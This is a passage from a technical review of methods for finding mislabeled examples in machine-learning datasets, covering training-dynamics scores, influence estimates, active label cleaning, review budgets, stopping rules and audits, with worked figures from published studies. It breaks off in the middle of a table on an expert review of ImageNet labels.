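The examples moved to the artificial class get no score, so a second run moves a different set and scores the first. Both runs stop at the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of the updates), roughly halfway through normal training, so together they take about as much compute as one full run. Mistakes that annotators repeat may score well above the cutoff and be missed, because the artificial class resembles random errors.

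#### Dataset cartography

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, give each example two coordinates. Confidence is the average probability of the given label over E epochs, and variability is the standard deviation of that probability:

confidence μ = (1/E) × Σ_e p_e(given label)

variability σ = √[ (1/E) × Σ_e (p_e(given label) − μ)² ]

If the model gives an example's label probabilities of 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.05 over four epochs, the confidence is 0.03 and the variability 0.01. The researchers call such an example hard to learn because the probability stays low. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9 give a confidence of 0.53 and a variability of 0.33, and they call that example ambiguous. They expected wrong labels to collect in the hard-to-learn region. Low confidence was also associated with disagreement among human annotators, so not every example in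 that region is mislabeled.

#### Loss trajectories

A third approach averages the loss itself. In video, Alwis, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Knows Best*, train a model on one set of recordings, save a copy after every epoch, and use all the copies to score the labels of other recordings:

cumulative sample loss = (1/E) × Σ_e loss_e(x, y)

The model never trains on the video it scores, so this is a held-out score. The drawback is having to store and run many copies of the model, 200 in their experiments, as well as doing the cross-validation needed to cover a whole dataset.

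Averaging an example's losses across epochs can rank examples differently from averaging their label probabilities. Suppose one example's label has a probability of 0.001 at an early epoch and 0.90 at a later one, while another's stays at 0.30. The average losses are 3.51 and 1.20, so the first example ranks higher. If the team averages the probabilities before taking the negative logarithm, the scores are 0.80 and 1.20, so the second ranks higher. Averaging losses can therefore give a lot of weight to a single bad epoch, even one at the start, when the model has had little training.

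Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Training Dynamics*, use a trained detector instead of a formula. They plant errors in a dataset, record the probability that one network assigns to each given label at every epoch, and train a second network to distinguish the histories of wrong and correct labels. They could then apply this detector to other datasets without retraining it, though it still depends on the planted errors having histories that resemble those of real errors.

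### Influence scores

Influence scores measure what an example does to the rest of the model. One version compares the loss on a set of trusted examples with and without it:

influence(i) = loss of the model trained with example i − loss of the model trained without it

A positive influence value means training on the example did harm. Feldman's memorization value is based on a similar comparison, but for the model's prediction on the example itself. Computing influence exactly requires retraining once per example, or 50,000 times for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. Influence functions estimate it without retraining by using the loss's gradients, which measure how the loss changes with the model's parameters.

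Deng, Chai and colleagues (2024) point out in *MisDetect* that this shortcut starts from a model already trained on the suspect labels, so if many of those labels are wrong, the estimates come from a poor model. Their system therefore uses influence only as a second check. It collects the examples with the highest losses in the first few epochs, trains a model on those with the lowest losses, and estimates how strongly each suspect would change that model. It removes the suspects with the largest effect and repeats the process until the losses indicate that the network has begun to fit wrong labels. On 15 datasets, its F1 score (the harmonic mean of hit rate and recall) was on average 14% higher than cleanlab's. This result is for the whole system, so it does not show how much the influence check contributed.

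### Comparisons on real label errors

Pickler and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison, testing combinations of scores, averaging methods, and held-out or ordinary predictions on image and tabular datasets with both real and planted errors. Each method flagged exactly as many examples as the dataset had wrong labels. Every missed error therefore corresponds to one false alarm, so hit rate and recall are equal, and no method can gain by flagging more or fewer examples than another.

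No method was best in every setting, and the order changed with the type of noise, the number of classes, the model and the length of training. The most reliable choice was to average the probabilities over all epochs of an ordinary training run and then compute the logit margin. Held-out predictions did not consistently improve the results, and for most methods other than confident learning, predictions from ordinary training worked better. The case against using the final training loss still holds, because averaging includes the early epochs, before much memorization has taken place, and the model makes its first prediction on an example before training on it. The averaged margin is a sensible default for a team that can log its own training run, but a team that has only a finished model needs examples that the model did not train on.

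Calibration may also help. A well-calibrated model is right, for example, on 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) finds a benefit in a benchmark of 19 text and tabular datasets labeled by simple automatic rules. These rules make most of their mistakes where they disagree or where few of them apply, so the errors are closer to those of real annotation than randomly flipped labels are. However, the validation labels were clean, and a team repairing its own dataset may not have any clean labels.

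#### Object detection

In object detection, a label consists of a box around an object and the object's class. The box may be missing, badly placed, drawn around nothing or given the wrong class. Schubert and colleagues scored all four errors by adding the detector's losses for class and position. They then reviewed the 200 highest-scoring candidates in each dataset. A candidate counted as a hit if it revealed at least one label error.

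| Dataset | Hit rate, all candidates | Hit rate, candidates for missing boxes only |
|---|---|---|
| BDD100k (driving) | 15.5% | not reported |
| KITTI (driving) | 47.5% | not reported |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 24.5% | 61.0% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 11.5% | 71.5% |
| Private set of car parts | not reported | 97.0% |

Schubert and colleagues' headline results of 71.5% and 97% apply only to missing boxes. In COCO and Pascal VOC, correctly labeled objects that the detector had failed to recognize produced very large losses and filled much of the list. Because the researchers had noticed that missing boxes were the most common error in these two sets, they kept only candidates that barely overlapped an existing box and reviewed the top 200 again. In Pascal VOC, this raised the hit rate from 11.5% to 71.5% with the same loss score. The private set probably suited the method well,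 since each picture centers on one car and a reviewer knows which parts a car should have.

To measure recall as well, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) had people search 1,497 KITTI images for pedestrians again and judge every box they found. Under one set of rules for size and certainty, the original labels lacked an adequate box for 330 pedestrians. Of these, the detectors YOLOX and Cascade R-CNN found 186 and 260, respectively. When the rules also included smaller pedestrians, as many as 66% of the errors went undetected.

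Most of these misses came from the detectors. A pedestrian that the detector does not propose as a candidate gets no score, so a better ranking formula cannot recover it. The experiment included the loss score of Schubert and colleagues and ObjectLab, a tool from the makers of cleanlab. Only one combination, YOLOX with the MetaDetect method, consistently did better than the detector's own predictions. Penquitt and colleagues thought ObjectLab probably did poorly because they had loosened its usual confidence limit.

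#### Language inference

An older comparison, Sweeney's *Comparing Methods for Automatic Identification of Mislabeled Data* (2021), used MNLI, a collection of about 400,000 sentence pairs. Each pair is labeled entailment if the second sentence follows from the first, contradiction if it contradicts the first, or neutral if it does neither. Sweeney applied three methods with the same language model, RoBERTa-large, then relabeled 102 flagged pairs from each method without seeing the given labels. The third method was an ensemble in the style of Brodley and Friedl, in which ten simple classifiers voted on each label.

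| Method | Pairs flagged | Source of the 102 reviewed pairs | Judged mislabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset cartography | 19,636 | top 500 | 88% |
| Confident learning (cleanlab) | 24,687 | top 500 | 55% |
| Ensemble | 20,684 | about 14,000 on which all ten classifiers rejected the label | 9.8% |

The ensemble's figure is not comparable with the others. Its votes could not rank the pairs within the unanimous group, so its sample came from about 14,000 pairs, while the cartography and cleanlab samples came from the 500 most suspicious. The gap between cartography and cleanlab is more informative and too large to be explained by chance in sampling. But one person judged all the pairs, and some pairs have more than one defensible label, so the 88% includes contested labels as well as mistakes.

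Cartography and cleanlab produced lists of similar length with 11,223 flagged pairs in common, but they shared fewer than a fifth of their top 500, and their rankings of the shared pairs were essentially uncorrelated. Someone reviewing only the top-ranked pairs would therefore have seen mostly different pairs depending on the method. Both lists contained about twice as many pairs labeled "neutral" as pairs with either of the other two labels. Sweeney suggests that models are less confident about this class because it has fewer distinctive features.

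Sweeney also removed the pairs on each list from the training data without review and retrained the model. Accuracy on MNLI's development set was 75.3% without cartography's list, compared with 78.3% without an equally large random set. The corresponding figures were 75.9% and 74.5% for the ensemble, and 35.4% and 76.0% for cleanlab. However, the model retrained without cleanlab's list also predicted "entailment" for every item in a separate test, so it had probably stopped distinguishing the classes. One training run is not enough to tell whether removing those pairs caused this.

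### Why artificial errors flatter the scores

Swayamdipta and colleagues tested the same score on artificial and real errors. They flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of commonsense questions with two possible answers, and trained a simple classifier to recognize the flipped labels by their confidence. Its F1 score was 100%. They then applied the classifier to the original labels and reviewed a sample of the examples it flagged. Only 67% of those from WinoGrande were mislabeled or ambiguous, as were 76% of those from SNLI, a language-inference dataset similar to MNLI.

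Recall on the real labels may have been far worse. The classifier flagged 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande examples, while reviewers judged 13% of a small sample of unflagged examples to be mislabeled or ambiguous. If that share held for the whole set, it contained about 5,000 such examples, of which the classifier found about 20.

The score was perfect partly because Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped labels only on easy examples, to avoid picking any that were already mislabeled. The model gave the original labels high probability, so the flipped ones stood out. People make more of their mistakes on difficult examples, where the model is also uncertain. For this reason, Sweeney did not use planted errors in the MNLI comparison.

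More elaborate artificial noise removes only part of the advantage. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compares random noise with noise based on a classifier's own confusions. With a share η of labels to corrupt, an example of class a gets the wrong label b with probability:

P(a → b) = η × exp(T_ab) / Σ exp(T_ak), summed over all classes k other than a

T_ab is how often a reference classifier mistakes class a for class b. The noise still depends only on the true class, so a sharp photograph of a cat is as likely to get a wrong label as a blurred one.

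Experiments also tend to plant many errors. *SELECT* (2025), a method for finding wrong transcriptions of text in photographs, reached an F1 score of 98.45% on a test set with half its labels corrupted, and a version of confident learning reached 95.82%. Flagging every example in that set would already give a hit rate of 50% and an F1 score of 67%. A detector that catches 98% of wrong labels and falsely flags 2% of correct ones would have a hit rate of 98% when half the labels are wrong, but only 60% when 3% are wrong, because correct labels then far outnumber wrong ones.

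Older results on artificial noise warrant the same caution. Pleiss and colleagues reported hit rates and recall of at least 90% for area under the margin at high levels of random noise, but all the methods they compared did worse at low levels on datasets with 100 or 200 classes. The trained detector of Jia and colleagues only sometimes outperformed area under the margin. On CIFAR-10 with 20% random errors, a new model trained without the suspected examples reached 91.1% accuracy using the detector and 90.2% using area under the margin. On CIFAR-100 with 40% errors, the figures were 60.8% and 61.3%.

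Schubert and colleagues also compared their loss score with a margin-type score on planted errors in BDD100k. With a detector trained on the original labels, the best F1 scores were 56.6% for loss and 52.7% for the margin. When 20% of the training labels were also wrong, the F1 scores fell to 36.0% and 34.7%. A quarter of the planted errors were missing boxes, which the margin cannot detect because it can only score existing labels. The small difference is therefore weak evidence that loss is better at finding wrong classes.

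Planted errors are more useful for finding out which kinds of mistake a score can detect. Alwis and colleagues planted two kinds in videos of gallbladder operations, whose labels mark the phases of surgery. They gave some segments the wrong phase label, and in other videos they swapped two neighboring phases. They then measured the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen mislabeled frame ranks above a randomly chosen correctly labeled one. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

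| Score and model | Wrong phase label | Phases in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Final-epoch loss, sequence model | 81.8% | 44.6% |
| Average loss over training, sequence model | 92.0% | 78.5% |
| Average loss over training, single-frame model | 98.4% | 48.1% |

Averaging the loss over training helped find both wrong labels and phases in the wrong order. The single-frame model was the best at finding wrong labels but no better than guessing at finding phases in the wrong order, because each frame still matched its own label. To find ordering errors, a team would need a model that takes the sequence into account, whichever loss-based score it uses.

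## Spending a limited review budget

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, 500 of them mislabeled, and a team has time for 1,000 reviews. If the team picks examples at random, it will find about 50 errors. If it reviews the top 1,000 examples in a loss ranking instead, and 40% of those are mislabeled, it will find 400. Correcting those 400 lowers the error rate from 5% to 1%, compared with 4.5% after random review. Each error takes an average of 2.5 reviews to find with the ranking and 20 without it.

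These figures assume that reviewers are always right. Suppose instead that they choose the wrong label 5% of the time and their labels replace the old ones. Random review then corrects about 47 errors and introduces about 47 new ones, for no net gain, while review guided by the ranking corrects 380 and introduces 30. On average, replacing labels helps only if the reviewers' error rate is lower than the share of wrong labels among the examples they review. A second opinion catches many reviewer mistakes but uses part of the budget, so the team has to decide how many labels to collect for each example.

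### Active label cleaning

Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, treat this as an optimization problem. Each of N examples has at least one label and may receive more. For example i, ŷ_i is the class with the most labels and y_i is the true class. With a budget of B labels, the goal is to:

maximize (1/N) × Σ_i 1[ŷ_i = y_i]

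subject to Σ_i (number of labels on example i) ≤ B

The bracket equals 1 if the majority label is correct and 0 otherwise, so the first line is the share of examples whose majority label is correct. Outside a simulation, the true label y_i is unknown, and the method assumes the majority label is correct. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail when annotators differ in experience, and it is even more doubtful for contested labels.

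The score that decides which example comes next is:

score = cross-entropy − entropy of the prediction

The cross-entropy is the familiar loss, averaged over the example's labels if it has several. The entropy is −Σ_k p_k ln p_k, and subtracting it moves ambiguous examples back in the queue. Here are the scores for the five photographs of cats, dogs and foxes used earlier to compare loss and margin:

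| Photograph | Loss | Entropy | Score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.22 | 0.39 | 2.83 (1) |
| B | 1.27 | 1.09 | 0.18 (3) |
| C | 1.14 | 0.72 | 0.42 (2) |
| D | 0.65 | 0.80 | −0.15 (4) |
| E | 0.07 | 0.30 | −0.23 (5) |

A label drawn at random from the model's probabilities would score 0 on average, so a positive score means the label is more surprising than expected given the model's uncertainty. B's score is barely positive, and B drops below C in the ranking.

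The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Train a model on the existing labels and score every example.
2. Take the example with the highest score and ask annotators to label it, one after another, until one class has more labels than any other. The original label counts as one vote.
3. Remove the example from the queue and take the next one.
4. After every b new labels, fine-tune the model on the updated labels and rank the remaining examples again.
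5. Stop when the budget runs out.

If the first annotator agrees with the original label, the review ends after one new label. Correcting a clear error takes two, because the first creates a tie and the second breaks it. At a hit rate of 40%, each example therefore needs 1.4 new labels on average. A budget of 1,000 labels would cover about 714 examples and correct about 286 errors, compared with 400 if every example needed only one label.

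Ambiguous examples take more labels to correct. Suppose an example with two possible classes has the wrong label, and only 70% of annotators would choose the right one. The first annotator has a 30% chance of repeating the mistake, which gives the wrong label a majority and ends the review. Otherwise there is a tie, which the next annotator breaks correctly 70% of the time. The procedure therefore corrects 49% of such errors and uses 1.7 labels per attempt on average, or about 3.5 labels per correction, compared with 2 for a clear error. It never revisits the other 51%, because an example leaves the queue permanently once one label has a majority.

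### Results of the simulations

Bernhardt and colleagues tested the procedure by simulating annotators. For the 10,000 photographs of CIFAR-10H, they drew each new label at random from the labels people had given that photograph, so hard photographs produced disagreement, as they would in practice. They also used 26,684 chest X-rays labeled for signs of pneumonia. The noisy labels were mainly extracted from radiology reports by a program, and the reference labels came from radiologists who had reviewed the images. For the X-rays, the researchers had to assume how often annotators would disagree, and they chose about one time in three on difficult images and never on the others.

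Using an ordinary network to select examples for review brought the labels to 90% correct with 2.5 times fewer new labels than random selection on CIFAR-10H, and 3 times fewer on the X-rays. But CIFAR-10H started at 85% correct and the X-rays at about 87%, so these savings apply to the first third of the errors in CIFAR-10H and the first fifth in the X-rays, which are probably the easiest to find.

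The researchers tested whether better labels make a better classifier. They took 5,000 CIFAR-10H photographs, 30% of them mislabeled, and relabeled about a third of the 5,000. They compared a network trained from scratch with a self-supervised one, which first learns from the images without labels.

| Model that ranks | Model trained on the result | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy with clean labels |
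|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 64.1% | 68.4% | 73.6% |
| Self-supervised | Ordinary | 64.1% | 70.9% | 73.6% |
| Ordinary | Self-supervised | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.7% |
| Self-supervised | Self-supervised | 78.7% | 80.3% | 80.7% |

Cleaning recovered 45% of the ordinary classifier's lost accuracy when the ordinary network ranked the examples, and 72% when the self-supervised network did. This difference fits the results of another test on CIFAR-10H, which measured memorization. The ordinary network reproduced 45.5% of the wrong labels it had trained on, and the self-supervised one 12.6%. In the table, self-supervised training also raised accuracy by 14.6 points before anyone relabeled a photograph. A team with a weak model should probably improve the model before it pays reviewers.

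#### How much the entropy term adds

The entropy term contributed little. In one CIFAR-10H simulation, 91.85% of the labels were correct at the end with the term and 91.02% without it. Adding the term raised a measure of efficiency over the whole budget, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.818 to 0.819 for a single model and from 0.820 to 0.823 for an ensemble of five. The effect was even smaller on the X-rays, so the researchers left the term out of that simulation. They suspected the effect was smaller because the X-rays have only two classes.

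The algebra supports them. If an example has one label, and the model gives that label a probability p, the two-class score simplifies to:

score = (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p)/p]

This is positive whenever the model favors the other class, and it falls steadily as p rises toward 0.5. Those examples therefore come first, in the same order as ranking by loss alone. The entropy term can only reorder examples whose label the model already favors, and few reviewers will get that far down the list.

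Updating the model during the review made more difference. After reviewers supplied 4,500 new labels on CIFAR-10H, 93.2% of the labels were correct when the ordinary network was fine-tuned after every 500, compared with 91.3% when it was never updated. Updating the self-supervised model added only 0.3 percentage points, because it had memorized fewer errors to begin with.

#### Better labels or a better model

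Bernhardt and colleagues also replaced their score with BALD, a measure from active learning, the study of which examples are most worth labeling. BALD gives high scores to examples on which plausible versions of a model disagree, and these tend to lie near the boundary between classes. Reviewing labels by BALD score corrected far fewer of them than active label cleaning did, but the classifier's accuracy was almost the same (68.3% versus 68.4%). The choice of score therefore matters more for correcting a dataset than for improving a classifier.

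Correct labels matter most in the data used for evaluation. In one experiment, 40% of the test labels were wrong, with errors that depended on the image. Measured against these labels, a model with a true accuracy of 65.8% scored 46.5%, ahead of a model with a true accuracy of 69.9%, which scored 45.9%. After the researchers relabeled a tenth of the images, 87% of which had been mislabeled, the two models were tied. After they relabeled a fifth, the better model led by 0.6 points. They recommend cleaning the test set to an acceptable level before spending anything on the training set.

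#### Rare classes

The method works less well when some classes are rare, because a model predicts rare classes badly and gives even their correct labels a high loss. In *Active Label Refinement for Robust Training of Imbalanced Medical Image Classification Tasks*, Khanal, Dai and colleagues (2024) adapted active label cleaning to a single annotator and tested it on ISIC-2019, a set of skin images with eight unevenly distributed diagnoses. They saw no further improvement as they cleaned more labels.

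One method trains only on images that probably have correct labels and adds the others back as experts relabel them. With 40% of the 17,731 training labels wrong, it matched the F1 score of a model trained on clean labels (0.767) after experts had relabeled 3,152 images. That is less than half the number of errors, so a classifier can recover without anyone correcting the whole dataset. However, the noise was uniformly random, which makes errors easier to separate from correct labels. A team whose dataset has rare classes could give each class its own share of the reviews, so that one difficult class does not use up the budget.

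### Weighing the annotators

Active label cleaning treats all annotators alike and closes a case at the first majority. ActiveLab, a method from the company behind the cleanlab software, takes account of who gave each label and how many labels an example already has. Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, score an example by the estimated probability that its current consensus label is correct:

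score = (w_M p_M + w_avg/K + Σ_j w_j p_j) / (w_M + w_avg + Σ_j w_j)

Here p_M is the model's held-out probability for the consensus label, and K is the number of classes. The value of p_j is P, the average rate of agreement among annotators, if annotator j chose the consensus label, and (1 − P)/(K − 1) otherwise. The weight w_j is larger for annotators who tend to agree with the others, w_M is larger for a model that predicts the consensus well, and w_avg is the average annotator's weight. The examples with the lowest scores each get one new label. The team then retrains the model and rescores every example, so a disputed example can collect more labels later.

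The term w_avg/K has the same effect as an extra annotator who considers every class equally likely. It lowers the score of an example with one label much more than that of an example with ten. In a task with ten classes, P = 0.8 and equal weights, one example might have a single label, to which the model gives a probability of 0.3. Another might have ten labels, split six to four, with the model giving the consensus 0.5. Without the term they score 0.55 and 0.49, so the disputed example comes first for review. Adding the term changes the scores to 0.40 and 0.46, which puts the example with one label first. Goh and Mueller reason that a second opinion on a neglected example is worth more than an eleventh on a fundamentally difficult one.

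With only two classes, this safeguard nearly disappears. The extra term is then 0.5, the lowest score a consensus label can have. If annotators of equal weight are evenly divided and the model gives both classes equal probability, the example scores 0.5 whether it has two labels or twenty. A team using ActiveLab with two classes should therefore set a maximum number of labels per example.

Goh and Mueller report that ActiveLab beat active label cleaning on a relabeling task with 2,000 sets of robot sensor readings, but several details of the experiment weaken this evidence. The annotators were simulated and made random errors 20% of the time. ActiveLab also combined labels by weighted consensus, while its competitors used a majority vote. Finally, the printed formula for active label cleaning gives suspicious examples high scores, but the experiment's stated rule was to relabel those with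 the lowest scores. If the code did the same, active label cleaning was used to select the least suspicious examples for review.

### Relabel, or label something new?

A team that also has unlabeled data could spend its budget labeling new examples. Goh and Mueller compared this with letting ActiveLab choose between labeling new examples and relabeling old ones. The mixed strategy did as well or better at every noise level they tried, and they consider relabeling vital when more than 20% of labels are wrong.

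In *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, Forhad and Shi (2026) set aside 20% of a fixed budget for relabeling by the same imperfect annotator. Relabeling even randomly picked examples visibly helped a model trained by active learning, but did very little for one trained on randomly chosen examples. They argue that asking one expert repeatedly is mathematically equivalent to asking several. That holds if the expert's errors are independent, like slips of the mouse, but an expert who misunderstands a class will give the same wrong answer again.

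*Clean or Annotate* (2021) includes loss ranking with early stopping as one way to choose which examples to relabel. Training stops once results on a separate development set have not improved for three epochs in a row.

*Training with Low-Label-Quality Data*, which describes work with data from Meta, treats ambiguous examples in the opposite way from active label cleaning. Its method discards examples whose labels look clearly wrong, along with some that are too easy to teach the model much. It keeps examples near the class boundary and has each one reviewed several times, which the paper calls multi-review, because these examples are hard to label but strongly influence what the model learns. Combining this pruning with multi-review outperformed an existing pruning method on public and internal data. The method suits a team that has plenty of data and mainly wants a good classifier. Discarding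 the clear errors is a poor choice if they belong to rare classes or if the dataset itself is the product.

### A test with pathologists

*Active Label Cleaning for Reliable Detection of Electron Dense Deposits* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to electron-microscope images of kidney tissue. Electron dense deposits are clumps of immune proteins that help doctors diagnose kidney disease. An image may contain many of them, with blurred edges. Five medical students drew boxes around the deposits, and three senior pathologists supplied the reference labels.

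The pathologists first corrected 40 randomly chosen images out of 747. The researchers trained one model on these corrections and another on the boxes that students and pathologists had both drawn. They compared both models' predictions with the students' boxes on the remaining images, sent the 40 images with the most serious disagreements to the pathologists, and repeated this until the pathologists had corrected 200 images. The models then corrected simple errors in the rest, and the pathologists reviewed the complicated ones. The researchers ranked images by disagreement between boxes rather than by loss, but the division of labor is the same.

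The table gives each detector's average precision, which combines hit rate and recall and counts a box as correct if it overlaps the reference box enough. The cost figures treat pathologists' work as ten times as expensive as students' work.

| Labels used for training | Average precision | Cost, relative to full expert labeling |
|---|---|---|
| Students only | 48.35% | 3.5% |
| Cleaned, method of Bernhardt and colleagues | 63.67% | 26.7% |
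| Cleaned, first 200 images chosen at random | 64.07% | 31.7% |
| Cleaned, first 200 images chosen by disagreement | 67.18% | 26.7% |
| Pathologists only | 70.13% | 100% |

The full method recovered most of the difference between student and expert labels for about a quarter of the cost. Choosing the first 200 images at random was enough to gain 15.7 of the 18.8 points. Selecting them by disagreement added the other 3.1 points and saved some expert time in the correction step. The method of Bernhardt and colleagues did slightly worse than random choice here, but they designed it for classifying whole images, not for finding objects in them.

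### When to stop

The simplest rule is to stop when the money runs out. A team with a flexible budget can instead track the hit rate, the share of examples in each recent batch that turned out to be mislabeled. Most research on when to stop comes from technology-assisted review, in which lawyers and medical researchers use a model to help search large collections for relevant documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) explains that if the hit rate in the last batch was x, finding the next hit will take about 1/x reviews. That is 2.5 reviews at a hit rate of 40% and 25 at 4%. The team stops when finding and correcting another error would cost more than the correction is worth.

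A cruder version is to stop after a fixed number of misses in a row. According to *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024), studies have found that this often leads to low recall or saves little work. Chance is part of the problem, because even with a true hit rate of 10%, a given set of 20 reviews has a 12% probability of containing no hits.

Neither rule measures recall. A falling hit rate means that the ranking has run out of errors it can detect, but errors that the model has learned from the annotators may still be near the bottom of the list. To check for these, reviewers have to look at examples that the ranking did not select.

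### Auditing what remains

A random audit checks examples drawn at random from the unreviewed part of the dataset. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* that flagged examples cannot replace this random sample, because a model selected them as likely to be mislabeled. In the example at the start of this section, 40% of the reviewed examples were mislabeled, compared with 5% of the whole dataset.

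After those 1,000 reviews, 100 of the remaining 9,000 examples are mislabeled. The team doesn't know this, so it checks 400 of them at random and finds, say, 4 errors. The best estimate is that 1% of the remainder, or 90 examples, is mislabeled, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 2.5%, or roughly 25 to 230 examples. Since the review found 400 errors, its recall was between 64% and 94%. An audit of this size can therefore rule out very low recall, but it is too small to distinguish a good review from a mediocre one.

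Greater precision requires many more checks. Yang and colleagues calculate that estimating recall to within 5 percentage points requires a random sample containing about 385 of the items sought, which means checking 38,500 documents if 1% are relevant. The dataset in the example has only 500 errors in total. Estimating the error rate takes fewer checks. For a batch of 1,000 labels of which 5% are wrong, Klie and colleagues give a margin of error of 4 percentage points after 100 checks and 2.75 points after 200.

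Often a team only needs to know whether the error rate is acceptable. With acceptance sampling, which the US military used to inspect equipment deliveries, the team can decide this without estimating the rate. It sets one error rate that it would accept, a higher one that it would not, and the risk it will take of each kind of wrong decision. In the sequential version, an inspector checks items one at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject the batch.

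Klie and colleagues simulated the sequential method on CoNLL 2003, a set of news sentences in which 6.4% contained a labeling error. They set the acceptable error rate at 1% and the unacceptable rate at 3%. The method needed about 92 sentences on average, while a confidence interval of the desired width required at least 803. On film reviews with a 2% error rate, which falls between the two limits, the method needed about 462 checks and the result was inconclusive. It saves the most checks when the labels are clearly good or clearly bad.

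*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) considers the countdown method seriously flawed because it ignores sampling variation. In this method, a team audits a sample to estimate the total number of errors, then reviews examples until it has found that many. Suppose the initial check of 200 examples finds 12 errors instead of the expected 10. The team then estimates a total of 600 errors, but the dataset contains only 500, so the review continues to the last example without reaching the target.

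A method by Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, builds the sampling variation into the stopping point. They designed it for datasets in which an AI model or a crowd supplies cheap labels and experts replace the doubtful ones. The team chooses a tolerated share of wrong labels ε and a risk α. Experts label a random sample, and for each possible threshold u on the uncertainty score, the team estimates the share of the whole dataset that has a score of at most u and a wrong label:

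L(u) = (1/n) × Σ_i 1[label i is wrong] × 1[score i ≤ u]

It then computes an upper confidence limit for L(u) and finds the lowest score at which this limit exceeds ε. Experts label every example at or above that score, and the rest keep their cheap labels. With probability at least 1 − α, at most a fraction ε of the final labels differ from those the experts would have chosen. The guarantee holds even if the score is useless, but experts then have to label far more examples.

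All these calculations assume the auditor is right, and at low error rates even a few auditor mistakes distort the result. An auditor who wrongly rejects 1% of correct labels will report about 4 errors in 400 correctly labeled examples, the same number as in the audit above. A second person should therefore check every error the auditor reports before the team uses the count.

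## What reviewers find in the flagged examples

Planted errors show what a score can detect, but people have to review the flagged examples to find out what it detects in a real dataset. Northcutt and colleagues, whose ImageNet corrections changed the model rankings discussed earlier, flagged suspect labels in ten widely used test sets and had people check more than 15,000 of them. On average, the reviewers rejected 51% of the flagged labels. A smaller expert review of ImageNet also covered unflagged images, and the recall estimated from it is much less encouraging.

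A test set is the part of a dataset that researchers hold back to measure a trained model. Its label errors are a reasonable guide to those in the training data, because dataset builders often label all the examples the same way and then split them. Three of the ten datasets had no separate test set, so Northcutt and colleagues examined those datasets in full. Training labels may well be worse, since builders usually check them less carefully, as *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) points out.

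### Ten test sets

The researchers used confident learning to estimate how many labels in each dataset were wrong, then flagged the same number of examples, ranked by the margin between their held-out probabilities. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, checked every flagged example in eight of the datasets and random samples from QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews.

Five workers reviewed each example independently. They saw it next to clear examples of the given class and of the class the model favored, and chose one of four answers: the given label, the model's label, both or neither. The two labels appeared in random order, so their position did not reveal which one was in the dataset. A flag counted as a hit if fewer than three of the five workers chose the given label alone.

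| Test set | Flags checked | Given label rejected | Majority for the model's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 (15%) | 10 (10%) |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 2,360 | 458 (19%) | 221 (9%) |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 275 | 54 (20%) | 18 (7%) |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2,235 | 585 (26%) | 318 (14%) |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 (54%) | 1,428 (26%) |
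| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 (55%) | 173 (13%) |
| Amazon Reviews (product reviews) | 1,000 | 732 (73%) | 302 (30%) |
| QuickDraw (doodles) | 2,500 | 1,870 (75%) | 1,047 (42%) |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 93 | 82 (88%) | 22 (24%) |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 275 (90%) | not reported |

Many of the rejected labels were not clear mistakes. In the nine datasets with a breakdown, a majority of workers preferred the model's label for only about 20% of the flags on average. For the other rejected labels, most workers chose "both" or "neither", or no answer had a majority. In IMDB, no answer had a majority for 552 of the 725 rejected labels. IMDB's labels come from the score each writer gave the film, so a label can match the score even if five readers cannot agree on whether the text is positive.

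The hit rate also depends on how closely the number of flags matches the number of errors. MNIST's labels are very clean because the people who wrote the digits were copying them from instructions. Confident learning estimated that 100 of the 10,000 labels were wrong, and the workers confirmed 15. AudioSet also had few flags, 307 among 20,371 clips, but nearly all were real errors, so a low error rate doesn't have to mean a low hit rate.

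The crowd work cost $1,623, or about 10 cents per example. Workers spent an average of five seconds on each judgment, so their verdicts may not be reliable.

### An expert review of ImageNet

To answer that, and to find out what the flags had missed, Northcutt and colleagues ran a slower review of ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use as its test set. They randomly drew one unflagged image from each of the 1,000 classes and one flagged image from each of the 934 classes that had any. The reviewers were the three researchers and an experienced data labeler, so they were experts in the labeling task rather than in zoology or machinery. They looked up unfamiliar classes and did not know which images the method had flagged.

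At least two experts reviewed each image independently, and they agreed on 77% of the images. They discussed the remaining 438 until they reached a consensus. Reviewing an image took 67 seconds on average, including the discussions.

The experts rejected the labels of 386 flagged images (41%) and 160 unflagged ones (16%). A flagged image was thus 2.6 times as likely to have a label problem. But the method had flagged only 5,440 of the 50,000 images, or about 11%, leaving 44,560 unflagged. Applying the experts' rates to both groups gives the recall:

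label problems among flagged images = 5,440 × 386/934 ≈ 2,250

label problems among unflagged images = 44,560 × 160/1,000 ≈ 7,130

recall = 2,250 / (2,250 + 7,130) ≈ 24%

The same calculation works for each of the experts' verdicts:

| Experts' verdict | Flagged images (of 934) | Unflagged images (of 1,000) | Estimated number in all 50,000 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
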